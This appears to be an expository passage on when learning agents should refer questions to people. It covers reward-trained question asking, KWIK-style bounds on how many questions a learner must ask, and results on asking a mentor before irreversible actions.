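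Training can improve the questions a model asks. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of details found. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks and vice versa. If we ignore the final reward, a question is worth asking when it has more than a 25% chance of being useful. A laboratory with few reviewers could raise this threshold to 50% by increasing the penalty to 0.3.

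In HiL-Bench, the simulated colleague was always available and had the answer to every relevant question, so the benchmark tests whether an agent asks, but not whether a busy expert would answer correctly. Its tasks also differ from the hardest research questions, where the missing fact may not be known to anyone yet.

### How many questions will a system need to ask?

Sometimes the number of questions passed to a person has a mathematical limit. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study a learner that either predicts the outcome of each case in a series or says "I don't know". It learns the true outcome only when it says "I don't know". The learner fails if it makes a single wrong prediction, so it may not guess, but there must also be a limit on how often it says "I don't know".

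Suppose a reaction may need any combination of three additives, A, B and C. There are eight candidate rules, from "needs none of them" to "needs all three", and exactly one is true. The learner keeps a list of the rules that fit everything it has seen. If all the rules on the list predict the same outcome for a new mixture, the learner gives that prediction, which must be right because the true rule is among them. If they disagree, it says "I don't know" and is told the outcome, which eliminates at least one rule. The learner therefore asks at most seven questions, because by then only the true rule is left.

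The learner can need answers to all seven questions. This happens when the reaction needs all three additives and the learner first sees a mixture with no additives, then each additive alone, then each pair, because every failure eliminates only one rule. If it sees the three pairs first, the answers eliminate four rules, then two, then one, so three questions are enough. A research system that chooses its own experiments could test the pairs first.

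The limit grows quickly when there are many possible rules and the learner is not allowed to make mistakes. For rules of this kind with 40 additives, such a learner may need to ask on the order of a million questions, whereas one that guesses "fails" whenever it is unsure makes at most 41 mistakes.

Allowing even one error can reduce the number of questions sharply. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) cites an earlier algorithm that makes at most k mistakes and says "I don't know" at most

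(k + 1) × N^(1/(k + 1))

times, where N is the number of candidate rules. With eight rules and one permitted mistake, the limit is five questions instead of seven. With 1,000 rules, it falls from 999 with no mistakes to 63 with one and 30 with two.

Noise increases the number of questions because a single observation no longer eliminates a rule. Li and colleagues give a limit on how many times a learner may need to say "I don't know" while estimating the probability of an event from repeated observations, such as how often a reaction succeeds. For an estimate within 5 percentage points with 95% certainty, the limit is 738. If each "I don't know" requires a new experiment, that limit is too high to be much use to a small laboratory.

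### When none of the rules is true

The guarantee also depends on the true rule being on the list. Suppose the reaction works whenever A or B is present, which is not one of the eight rules. The learner first sees A alone and asks, because the rules disagree. The reaction works, which leaves "needs none of them" and "needs only A". The learner then sees B alone and asks again, because those two rules disagree. The reaction works, which leaves only "needs none of them". The learner now wrongly predicts that the reaction will work without any additives, and it will never ask another question.

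Li and colleagues point out that the limit on questions still holds here, but the predictions can be wrong. With only two possible outcomes, the learner cannot discover the error. It asks only when some surviving rules predict success and others predict failure, so every reply agrees with at least one of them and the list never becomes empty. With more possible outcomes, it might discover the error. For example, if the surviving rules predict yields of 20% and 40% and the measured yield is 70%, the learner can conclude that all of them are wrong.

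A practical remedy is to check some of the confident answers as well. If 10% of a system's confident answers are wrong and a person checks a random 5% of them, the person will find the first error after 200 confident answers on average. These checks take time away from the referred cases, but without them a team could wrongly conclude that a system has learned the subject because it refers fewer questions.

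In *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Szita and Szepesvári find that learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems, when the learner's candidate models may all be somewhat wrong. Researchers are usually in this situation, because the correct explanation may be one that nobody has proposed.

### Asking before an irreversible action

Some mistakes do damage that no later success can make up for. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. They multiply the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get its overall chance, because a single catastrophe can't be undone. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding it throughout.

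The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many regions, and knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. An agent that asks too rarely gets no guidance in most regions and has to guess.

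The positive result further assumes that the agent knows a family of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn by standard methods. It also assumes that the mentor's action in one situation works nearly as well in a similar one, with a loss at most proportional to the distance between them. Some versions of the result require that the situations are not too concentrated on a few cases.

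Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that asks the mentor at random times to learn which policy best matches the mentor's. It also asks whenever a situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. As the number of decisions grows, the share on which the agent asks falls towards zero, and so does its additional risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor. The random questions also address the weakness of the additive example, because they can reveal errors where the agent is confident.

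The questions become rarer at a rate that depends on how many features describe each situation. For n features and T decisions, the limit on questions grows roughly as T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)), and the limit on additional risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n + 1)). The table gives both limits for a million decisions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Features | Limit on questions | Limit on additional risk |
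|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

With ten features, the agent may have to ask about most decisions, and the guarantee allows a substantial additional risk. These are upper limits, so a real agent might do much better. A laboratory robot that chooses among a few temperatures could come closer to the favourable case than an agent whose situation includes a dataset, a literature and a plan.

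The agent in that paper only has to avoid catastrophe, which a research system could often do by doing nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that also have to achieve something, in environments where some actions permanently close off others. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often. The guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent that learns from a reviewer who habitually treats weak evidence as "no effect" can meet the guarantee and make the same mistake.
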